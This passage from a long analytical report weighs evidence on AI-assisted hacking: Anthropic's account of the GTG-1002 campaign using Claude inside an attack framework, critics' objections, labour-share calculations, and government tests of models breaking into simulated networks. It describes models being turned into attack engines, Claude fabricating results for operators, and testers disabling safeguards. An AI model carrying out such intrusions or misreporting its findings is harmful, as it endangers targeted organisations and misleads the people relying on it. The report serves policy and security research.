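| GTG-1002, a Chinese state group according to Anthropic | Claude, version unknown | Nearly all, after people chose the targets | People approved key steps; Claude did most of the rest | A handful of intrusions, some with data theft |
| GTG-2002, a criminal | Claude, version unknown | All, from finding targets to writing ransom notes | A person, but Anthropic's accounts differ on how closely | Data theft from several organisations; payments unknown |
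| Chinese group targeting Vietnam | Claude, version unknown | 12 of 14 ATT&CK tactics | People, with Claude as an assistant | Probable intrusions, which Anthropic does not state as certain |
| APT28, with PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Collecting data on an infected computer | People, through requests written in advance | Attacks on Ukrainian officials; losses unknown |
| Unknown author of PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | Disguising the malware | The author, through requests written in advance | None |
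| Users linked to APT5 and APT15 | ChatGPT; some interest in DeepSeek | Research, scanning and tool-building | People | None reported |
| Chinese-language phishing group | ChatGPT; some interest in DeepSeek | Phishing emails and malware development | People | None that OpenAI could verify |

On this evidence, GTG-1002 was an exception in 2025 for how much it left to the AI, though the tasks it asked for were common. OpenAI's and Google's findings don't contradict Anthropic's, because the companies were mostly answering different questions. OpenAI and Google looked for abilities that attackers couldn't have got elsewhere. They probably wouldn't have found any in the September campaign either, since Graham told Congress that it involved no fundamentally new techniques. The campaign stood out for the amount of skilled labour that Claude replaced, which can help an attacker a great deal even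 without new techniques.

A larger set of cases supports the same reading. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67 percent) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 percent) had used it to move through a victim's network. GTG-1002 was the riskiest actor Anthropic had observed, scoring the maximum of 100 on a scale that combines the actor's threat, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm.

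GTG-1002 used Claude for 30 techniques across 13 tactics, a range similar to that of dozens of medium-risk actors and only one tactic more than the group targeting Vietnam, so the range of methods doesn't explain its score. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework, which let Claude carry out one stage after another. They also found that the share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise, but more actors were also asking for help inside networks they had already entered. The September campaign looks like an early and extreme case of a practice that was becoming more common.

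### What the developers couldn't see or didn't publish

Each company sees only what users do on its own platform. In its October report, OpenAI noted that attackers increasingly seemed to use several models, and that it couldn't verify what they did elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also noted that attackers used different models at different stages. Dividing the work this way could hide a highly automated operation. If a group wrote its framework with ChatGPT and ran it on DeepSeek, OpenAI would see some ordinary programming questions and might well conclude that its model had given only modest help.

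Publication distorts the picture in the other direction because companies write up cases that are serious, new or instructive. Anthropic said the cases in its 2026 collection "aren't typical misuse". The 832 accounts are also a selection, since Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify, which may favour long or elaborate operations over brief and clumsy ones. The percentages describe only that set and don't measure what share of all hackers use AI in a given way.

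Commercial interests can also bias a developer towards finding that its model gave criminals nothing new. Outsiders cannot check a claim such as "no novel capabilities" without access to the conversations it is based on.

The largest gap in these reports is data on failed attacks. For the September campaign, Anthropic gave the number of targets and an approximate number of successes. For GTG-2002, it gave at least 17 affected organisations but not how many others the criminal tried and failed to enter. OpenAI counted more than 40 networks of accounts that it had disrupted since February 2024, but these include scams and propaganda, and the figure doesn't measure how often hackers succeeded. Anthropic describes one clear failure, in which North Korean hackers opened four accounts and gave up after automated checks banned two of them, before they had sent any requests. Nobody knows how many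 others gave up because the model refused, made too many mistakes or was no better than their existing tools. Without those cases, nobody can calculate a success rate for attackers using AI.

The reports also omit users whom developers didn't detect. Anthropic's investigators used ad hoc searches to find the group targeting Vietnam, and the company built new detection systems afterwards, so similar groups could easily have escaped notice before then. Open-weight models may have no developer monitoring their use. Investigators could identify the model PROMPTSTEAL used because they had the malware's code, which included the model's name.

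## What outside experts disputed

Security specialists began criticising Anthropic's report within a day of its release. Some doubted that the campaign had happened as described, since Anthropic had given them no way to check. Others accepted that hackers had misused Claude but thought the AI had done less than Anthropic claimed, or that ordinary tools would have worked just as well. An invented campaign would not support a cap, and neither would a real one that didn't need advanced AI. The second would instead be an argument for better passwords and faster patching, because a limit on training models would not have protected the victims.

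### Missing technical evidence

Reports on hacking campaigns usually list indicators of compromise, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticized the omission in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop: "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." In another post, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, he guessed that security products probably already detect the open-source tools the hackers used, and that Anthropic didn't want to be criticized for that.

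Other specialists made the same complaint. One, who writes as djnn, listed what such a report should include: which tools the attackers used, what they took, who is at risk, and how a response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. Djnn found none of this and concluded that the paper "smells like bullshit", according to the technology news site The Stack. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said in a news story reposted on szmer.info that Anthropic had made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence.

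In response, Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Logan Graham later testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security that the partners included other leading AI developers. This partly answers the practical complaint, since those partners could look for the same attackers. But it gives people who doubt the story little new evidence, because Klein didn't name the recipients and outsiders can't ask them what they found.

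Publishing the indicators would have helped outsiders establish that the campaign took place and who ran it. It would not have resolved the dispute about autonomy, because indicators such as network addresses can't show whether a person or an AI agent chose the next step.

In October 2025, the security company Volexity published a report, with indicators, on a hacking group with suspected links to China, and concluded with high confidence that the group was using language models. Volexity had no access to the group's conversations with a model. It inferred AI use from the speed and variety of the campaigns and from some nonsensical decisions, and acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove it, The Stack reported. Anthropic, by contrast, had the conversations but published no indicators. A convincing public case would need both kinds of evidence.

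Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks and then listed what nobody outside the company knew, including which tasks AI had really accelerated compared with standard tools, how the chains of agents worked, where the model hallucinated, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the results were. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Anthropic's report and Klein's interviews give partial answers about the human reviews and the hallucinations, but the comparison with standard tools is still missing. That comparison matters most for judging whether Claude gave the attackers real uplift, which it may not have done even if everything Anthropic reported about the events is true.

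*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* raises the more drastic possibility that Claude invented the information it supposedly stole. The article attributes this suggestion to Anthropic, but the company admitted only that Claude occasionally fabricated results, and its investigators had validated a handful of intrusions. If those intrusions were also imaginary, the campaign would have consisted of a lot of scanning and some false claims by Claude, but none of the critics offered evidence for that.

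Beaumont, djnn and Zugec had good reason to withhold belief, and if the campaign didn't happen as described, an argument for a cap that relies on it fails. But missing proof is only weak evidence that Anthropic's account is false. Anthropic has also since become more open, publishing indicators for several newer operations in its September 2026 collection of misuse cases, including attackers' network addresses and the names of their malware. It evidently came to see the risk of publishing such details as acceptable.

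### Why hackers would get better results than other users

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the report because it didn't match his own experience of AI. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time, when everyone else had to put up with flattery, refusals and hallucinations. Ars Technica added that legitimate security testers and software developers were still reporting only incremental gains from AI. If Tentler is right, Anthropic has misdescribed what Claude did, and the campaign isn't evidence of what such models can do.

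Part of his question misreads Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent, which is the share of the work that Claude did. Claude could do nearly all the work and still fail often. By Anthropic's account, most of the attempted intrusions failed, and operators had to check Claude's claims.

Hackers can also tolerate more failure than most users, because a hacker who tests a hundred stolen passwords needs only one to work. They can easily check the result of many steps in an intrusion, such as whether a password opens an account. The attackers had Claude test its code before they used it, so they could discard many of its mistakes without reading them. An unreliable assistant is much less useful to a consultant like Tentler, who has to give clients accurate findings and stay within agreed limits.

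His premise that nobody else was getting such results was also doubtful by late 2025. CyberScoop noted that an AI tool from the startup XBOW had topped leaderboards at companies such as HackerOne, which reward people for reporting security flaws. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* pointed to Hexstrike, which lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools but still needs much human intervention and expertise. These examples make it less surprising that a skilled group with its own framework got more out of Claude than a person typing questions into it, but they don't prove Anthropic's account, since finding flaws is only one stage of an intrusion. Ars Technica's wider judgement that automating a long chain of tasks with so little human input remained "elusive" looks weaker now, because AI agents carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described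 in 2026.

### The suspicion of marketing

According to Digitpatrox, cybersecurity researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff", though he agreed that AI was a "super boost". *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* makes a milder version of the charge, saying that AI companies sometimes stress the harm their products can cause to show how powerful they are. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that regulators would get rid of open-source models.

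The Stack supported the suspicion about corporate motives with an earlier episode. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could read source code and identify complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, checked Clinton's example and pointed out that Opus appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. This episode is better evidence than a general suspicion of corporate motives because it involves the same company, the same subject and a claim that an outsider could check.

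Still, believing an impressive result too readily, as Clinton did, is quite different from making up a month of hacking. If the marketing charge has merit, it is a stronger reason to doubt the claims about autonomy and uplift than to doubt that the campaign happened.

### Why Chinese spies would use Claude

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that the operation had happened but found its design odd for espionage. She told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers have access to their own private models, and that companies like Anthropic are much better placed to notice abuse than anyone overseeing an open-source model. In the hackers' position, she would have built something in-house. She concluded that they "did want to be seen", perhaps to show Washington that Beijing could do what Americans feared. A security researcher known as The Grugq asked in The Stack why China's hackers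 had to use Anthropic if China was doing so well in the AI race.

Graham told the House committee that the hackers used an American model because it was better, and that US limits on chip exports had kept Chinese developers from training models as good. This explanation serves Anthropic's interests, since the company favours those limits, but it also fits the behaviour of other hackers. Chinese groups used ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025, despite the monitoring. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, had relied on Claude in an espionage operation against about fifty organisations.

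Saade's theory also doesn't easily explain why the group tried so hard to hide. Its disguised traffic, many accounts and cover story would be strange in a campaign meant to get caught. A simpler possibility is that the group didn't mind much if Anthropic eventually noticed. It lost some accounts when it was caught, but by then it had apparently passed some of its access to other teams. The group may also have used Chinese models for more sensitive work, which Anthropic couldn't have seen.

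If the hackers used Claude to send a message, their choice is weak evidence that they needed it, and the claim of uplift loses support. If Graham is right, state hackers risked using a monitored American service because the alternatives were noticeably worse. That would be some evidence that a model's quality matters to attackers, and a training cap can protect people from them only if it does.

### How much of the work AI did

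Klein himself conceded much of the critics' case about autonomy. He told CyberScoop that people had done the hardest part, which was building the framework, and had reviewed Claude's results between steps. Like Graham, he estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. But he said the group still needed a human operator, and that this was why Anthropic hadn't called the campaign fully automatic.

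Klein sounded less cautious in VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon*, where he said that what once took specialised skills "now requires basic prompting knowledge". That is hard to reconcile with a framework that took skilled people a lot of work to build. His account to CyberScoop is more specific and fits the report better.

Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly believed Anthropic's account but doubted how much of the work it attributed to AI. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model", with AI doing the steps and people supervising the important decisions. She doubted the 90 percent figure because people had to correct Claude's errors. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University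 found details such as the invented findings and the low number of victims believable, but thought Anthropic had probably overstated Claude's independence. The operators' reported commands support the idea of a hybrid. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* cites The Wall Street Journal as reporting that people typed things like "yes, continue" but also asked Claude whether it was sure about a result that looked wrong, and knowing when to ask that takes experience.

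How large the human share looks depends on what one counts. In the timings of Anthropic's two worked examples, people account for at most 14 percent of the hours. Their share is smallest if the operator spent 2 minutes on a task that took Claude 4 hours:

2 ÷ (2 + 240) ≈ 0.8 percent

Anthropic's own estimate was 10 to 20 percent of "total effort".

None of this includes building the framework. Anthropic hasn't said how long that took, so take an invented figure of 600 hours, roughly a month's work for four developers. Spread over 30 targets, it comes to 20 hours each. Suppose that Claude then spent 10 hours on each target and the operator half an hour, which are the longest times in the two examples added together. Without the building time, people did about 5 percent of the work. With it, they did

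(20 + 0.5) ÷ (20 + 0.5 + 10) ≈ 67 percent

Claude may get more or less done in an hour than a person does, so the human labour it replaced is perhaps a fairer measure. One operator working 40 hours a week for three weeks would have worked 120 hours. Klein estimates that Claude replaced ten people, who would have worked 1,200 hours in that time. On those figures the operator did 9 percent of the work, and adding the 600 building hours raises the human share to 38 percent.

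| What one counts | Human share |
|---|---|
| Time in Anthropic's worked examples | About 1–14% |
| "Total effort", as Anthropic estimated it | 10–20% |
| Labour, with Claude counted as ten people | 9% |
| The same labour, plus 600 invented hours of building | 38% |
| Time per target, plus 20 invented hours of building | 67% |

Whether to include the building time depends on the question. An estimate of how much human work the group would need to attack its next target should leave it out, because the framework already exists. If the group reused the framework on 300 targets, the building time would fall to 2 hours per target and the human share to 20 percent. But the building time does matter to whether a less skilled group could have run the same campaign in September 2025, since that group would have had to build a framework first. Anthropic's figure applies only to the question about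 the next target, although the company also used the campaign to warn about less experienced attackers.

Live Science concluded that, for most experts, the significance of the attack didn't depend on whether Claude did 50 or 90 percent of the work. But the difference is large. With the same human effort, attackers could hit about twice as many targets as before if AI did half the work, and ten times as many if it did 90 percent. If the lower figure is right, Anthropic's description of the campaign is wrong on an important point and the uplift is much smaller, though a state would still be glad to double its hackers' output.

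### Old tools and few successes

Some experts doubted that the hackers had gained much from Claude, a criticism that applies even if Anthropic's account of what Claude did is accurate. Ars Technica quoted Beaumont as saying, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." It also reported that many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack code that hackers have used for decades. Such tools are useful, Ars Technica wrote, but they hadn't meaningfully increased hackers' abilities or made their attacks more severe. Mitrokotsa thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have made the work similarly efficient. If so, Claude helped the attackers little, and they could have carried on without it under any cap.

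Anthropic agrees that the techniques were old but says the combination was new, and some outside experts share that view. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial and not scary". He was worried because AI largely directed them, with people assisting it. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who once led security at Mozilla, similarly argued at the House hearing that AI creates few new types of threat but sharply reduces the time, cost and skill that an attack requires. Metasploit supplies attack code, but a person still has to decide when to use it and what to do with the result, whereas Claude made many of those decisions in this campaign.

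The two sides are partly using different definitions of uplift. Beaumont seems to use the term for attacks that defenders haven't seen before. Anthropic judges uplift in its 2026 report by how much AI adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth. By that standard, attackers gain some uplift if AI lets them try simple, familiar techniques on many more targets in the same amount of time.

Beaumont also expected the operational impact to be close to zero, because existing products detect the tools that Claude used. He was too optimistic about this campaign, since the group got into several organisations, including major technology companies. Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it in time. According to figures Coates cited from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws in their network edge devices and took a median of 32 days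 to do it, while attackers could exploit known flaws on a mass scale in a median of 5 days. Card complained in The Stack that attackers still wreck organisations with simple scripts because those organisations use bad passwords and don't patch their servers. He meant this as a reason to worry less about AI, but if simple methods work on so many organisations, a machine that applies them cheaply could do a great deal of damage.

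The low success rate is a stronger objection. Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was if only a few of about 30 attempts succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods would have done better. Nobody has published a success rate for a human team against the same organisations, so we don't know. But the labour figures above show how much higher that team's success rate would have had to be to match the campaign's results with the same amount of human work.

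If four intrusions succeeded, the highest number in press reports, one operator working 120 hours would have spent 30 hours per success. A team of ten would have spent 1,200 hours in the same period and needed 40 successes to match that, more than there were targets. On this count the automation was clearly worthwhile despite the failures. But if the total includes the 600 hypothetical hours of building, each success took 180 hours, and the human team would have needed only about seven successes out of 30 to match that, which a good team might well manage. The calculation also assumes a single operator, whereas Anthropic refers to "operators" and doesn't say how many there were.

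So the critics' doubt about usefulness is reasonable if the builders use the framework only once, but much weaker if they keep using it. The strength of the doubt also depends on Anthropic's guess that Claude replaced ten people. If the true number was three, the human team would have worked 360 hours and, even without counting the framework, would have needed only 12 successes to match the operator's efficiency. Tests that give models and people the same task can settle how many skilled people a model replaces, which interviews and logs can't.

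## Controlled tests of what the models could do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models on hacking tasks under controlled conditions since 2023. Its results, and those of private testers, suggest that models on sale in September 2025 could have done the work Anthropic described if people and a framework guided them. They probably couldn't have carried out a whole intrusion alone. By November 2026 the best models could do so, at least on a test network with no defenders responding.

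### How the tests work

The simplest tests are short, isolated tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the tester hides a "flag" in a computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Such tasks are cheap to repeat, and the tester knows for certain whether the model succeeded. But each one tests only a few skills, and an intrusion takes many steps in a row. A model that succeeds at 80 percent of steps will get through ten without a failure only about 11 percent of the time:

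0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

If the model gets three tries at each step and something reliably detects its failures, each step succeeds 99.2 percent of the time, and all ten succeed 92 percent of the time. Real failures are less independent than this calculation assumes, since a model that gets stuck once often gets stuck again. Still, the calculation shows why a framework that repeats failed steps, or a person who spots false claims, can make an unreliable model useful.

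A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. It does not measure how long the model can keep working. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80 percent of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out two weeks after Anthropic detected the campaign. The horizon is longer at a 50 percent success rate.

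A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

The range leaves out much of what protects a real company. Nobody watches for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. An attack that a security team would stop within minutes can therefore get full marks. The testers also planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew a way through existed. A good score shows that a model can attack a small, badly protected network once somebody has given it access.

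### Whether models of September 2025 were good enough

By mid-2025 the best models succeeded about half the time at some hacking tasks that would take an expert over an hour, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In early 2023 the limit was tasks that would take an expert under ten minutes. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience.

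*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, describes a sharp rise in scores at about the time of the campaign. On Irregular's hardest private tasks, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60 percent by late autumn. On Cybench, a public benchmark, scores rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025. This answers part of Dan Tentler's objection that attackers were getting results nobody else could. But scores rose so steeply that it matters which model the attackers used, and Anthropic hasn't named it. Irregular also changed its frameworks over the period, so not all of the improvement came from the models.

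Irregular judged that even in late 2025, models fell short of fully autonomous intrusions. They were good at individual steps, such as writing a correct command, but bad at strategy. They lost track of what they had found, drifted from the goal and failed to find another route when one was blocked. GTG-1002's framework and operators supplied much of what models lacked. This makes it more likely that Claude was the "execution engine" described in Anthropic's report than the planner. Irregular considers the campaign consistent with its own tests, although it relies on Anthropic for the facts.

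An experiment on somewhat older models shows how much a framework can add. Researchers tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 2024, on ten simulated networks. No model completed a multi-stage attack on any of them without help. Anthropic reported that models succeeded on nine of the ten when given a purpose-built attack toolkit. The researchers had built some of the toolkit with these networks in mind, so the gain would probably be smaller on an unfamiliar network.

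Sonnet 4.5 needed less help. On one simulated network, it succeeded in two of five trials with only standard tools. But on five of the nine ranges Anthropic used, it made no meaningful progress without a specialised toolkit. These results suggest that a model of that generation in a good framework would succeed sometimes and fail often, which is what Anthropic reported for the campaign.

### How fast the ability has grown

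In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

h × 2^(t/d)

A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by 2.8 over a year, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of period. The earlier trend includes the slower progress of 2023, while the later one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

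The faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's tests on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

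Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend. If the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, it would have reached about 40 minutes by early April. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert over eight hours, on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the jump a little, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time. Mythos Preview's horizon is unknown, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and the testers had no harder tasks to find where it fails.

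Results on The Last Ones show the same jump. The table combines AISI's tests with a later one that AISI ran jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the joint test. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
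|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11, level with GLM-5.2 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10; a newer version, 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Mid-2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models in the joint test | By mid-2026 | 28.5 | Up to 6 or 7 of 10 |

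The models GTG-1002 could have used in mid-September 2025 all predated Opus 4.5 and, working alone, would probably have completed at most a third of the steps. Seven months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them.

Ten attempts are so few that luck could explain why the newer version of Mythos Preview finished six times and the first version three. But the newer version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a range based on industrial systems, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a later version of an existing model can be noticeably more capable, even without a new release.

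### Larger token budgets

Testers usually stop a model after a set number of tokens to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 this made little difference, because most models got stuck early and would not have benefited from more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports separate tests by the institute and Irregular with much higher limits. They found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

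Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, a gain of around 5.4 points for each of the roughly 4.6 doublings. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. A spy agency could afford thousands of these attempts, so a test that stops at 2 million tokens may mostly measure how much the tester was willing to spend.

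The time horizons above are therefore too low. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple framework so that it could compare models over time. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The underestimate is probably smaller for the models available to GTG-1002, because older models gained less from extra tokens.

A training cap doesn't limit inference compute, so attackers could get more out of a permitted model by paying for longer runs, if the model is recent enough to use them well. Better software around the model may also help. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap piece of software around the models then closed the gap, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). Ranking models by their unaided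 scores can therefore be a poor guide to which ones are safe to leave in use.

### A hardened network

After Mythos Preview's success, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI didn't plant a route through the network, so the models had to find one that the builders hadn't intended.

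AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, losing a twelfth to an unrelated technical fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, failed every time, though more time or tokens might have helped it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

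*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. It is no longer safe to assume that models can't invent anything new, though Kevin Beaumont's point that the 2025 attackers weren't doing so was fair at the time.

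Several test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results don't describe the publicly available versions. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to its alerts. The testers had also turned off some of Windows's built-in protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so in effect they began with a foothold in the network.

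Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access. The network had no cloud systems or real users, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this left fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do.

It also believes the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest level. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in other tests the model never succeeded against fully hardened targets, although it scored 100 percent on isolated network attacks.

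The same tests suggest that the models' stealth lags behind their other skills. On tasks that involve evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. An alert security team may therefore still stop a model that can get through Zero Energy, but nobody has shown this either way, because AISI's published ranges don't include such a team.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

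In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, then ran them on its cyber ranges.

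On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both were further behind on the ranges. On the range called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading hacking model. The headline lag of 4 to 7 months is therefore for the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek's lag on this range was longer.

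AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. If they lost track, a good framework might make up much of the shortfall. Attackers could also afford many more attempts. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run. The extra runs help only if DeepSeek doesn't fail at the same step every time.

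Opus 4.5 came out two months after Anthropic detected the September campaign, so by June 2026 anyone could download a model that was probably at least as good at hacking as the one GTG-1002 had used. A training cap imposed after that would not remove the model unless governments also tried to suppress existing copies.

The joint test with CAISI covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which became the strongest open-weight model at hacking. One part used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known Chrome flaws into a working attack. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, Kimi K3 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent. The Decoder reported that the US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

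The difference was smaller on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. No model had completed it before April 2026. This result is probably more relevant than the one on browser flaws to a campaign like GTG-1002's, which used familiar techniques. Kimi K3 also helped with the attacks without refusing, whereas the testers had to disable safeguards on the US models.

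CAISI has tracked American and Chinese models since early 2025 on a scale similar to chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Chinese models have improved steadily but have stayed behind American ones. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests this could be one reason Kimi K3 is weak at writing attack code, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and the outputs would have taught it little about hacking. The scores fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, such as less training on security work.

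A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. The July comparison can't show how soon an open-weight model will match that score, because GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before the jump in April.

### What tests and case reports can each establish

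Tests can separate a model's contribution from everything else in an attack. In the Zero Energy test, AISI gave three models the same goal on the same network, and the two newer ones always succeeded while the older one always failed. This result is much better evidence that a model's quality matters than GTG-1002's choice of Claude is, because that choice had several possible explanations. Tests also record failures, which developers' reports mostly leave out.

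These tests are less useful for comparing AI with the tools hackers already had. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, not the time a real team took. As Zorz notes, AISI also didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, and that was Claude's role in 2025. Logan Graham's estimate that Claude did the work of ten people therefore remains untested.

Case reports include real victims and human help, which tests leave out. GTG-1002 got into several organisations with a model that probably couldn't have got halfway through an undefended practice network by itself. A government that called models dangerous only once one had finished The Last Ones alone would have waited until April 2026, seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign.

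## Evidence from attackers' servers and government alerts

In 2026, several hackers using AI agents left their servers open to anyone on the internet, and security researchers found attack tools, logs and stolen files there. The FBI has issued alerts, and companies that investigate break-ins have described what they saw. This evidence doesn't depend on a developer's account of its own users. Because none of it concerns GTG-1002, it can't confirm what Anthropic wrote about that campaign, but it can show whether similar attacks work and which tasks people still do themselves.

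### What attackers left on open servers

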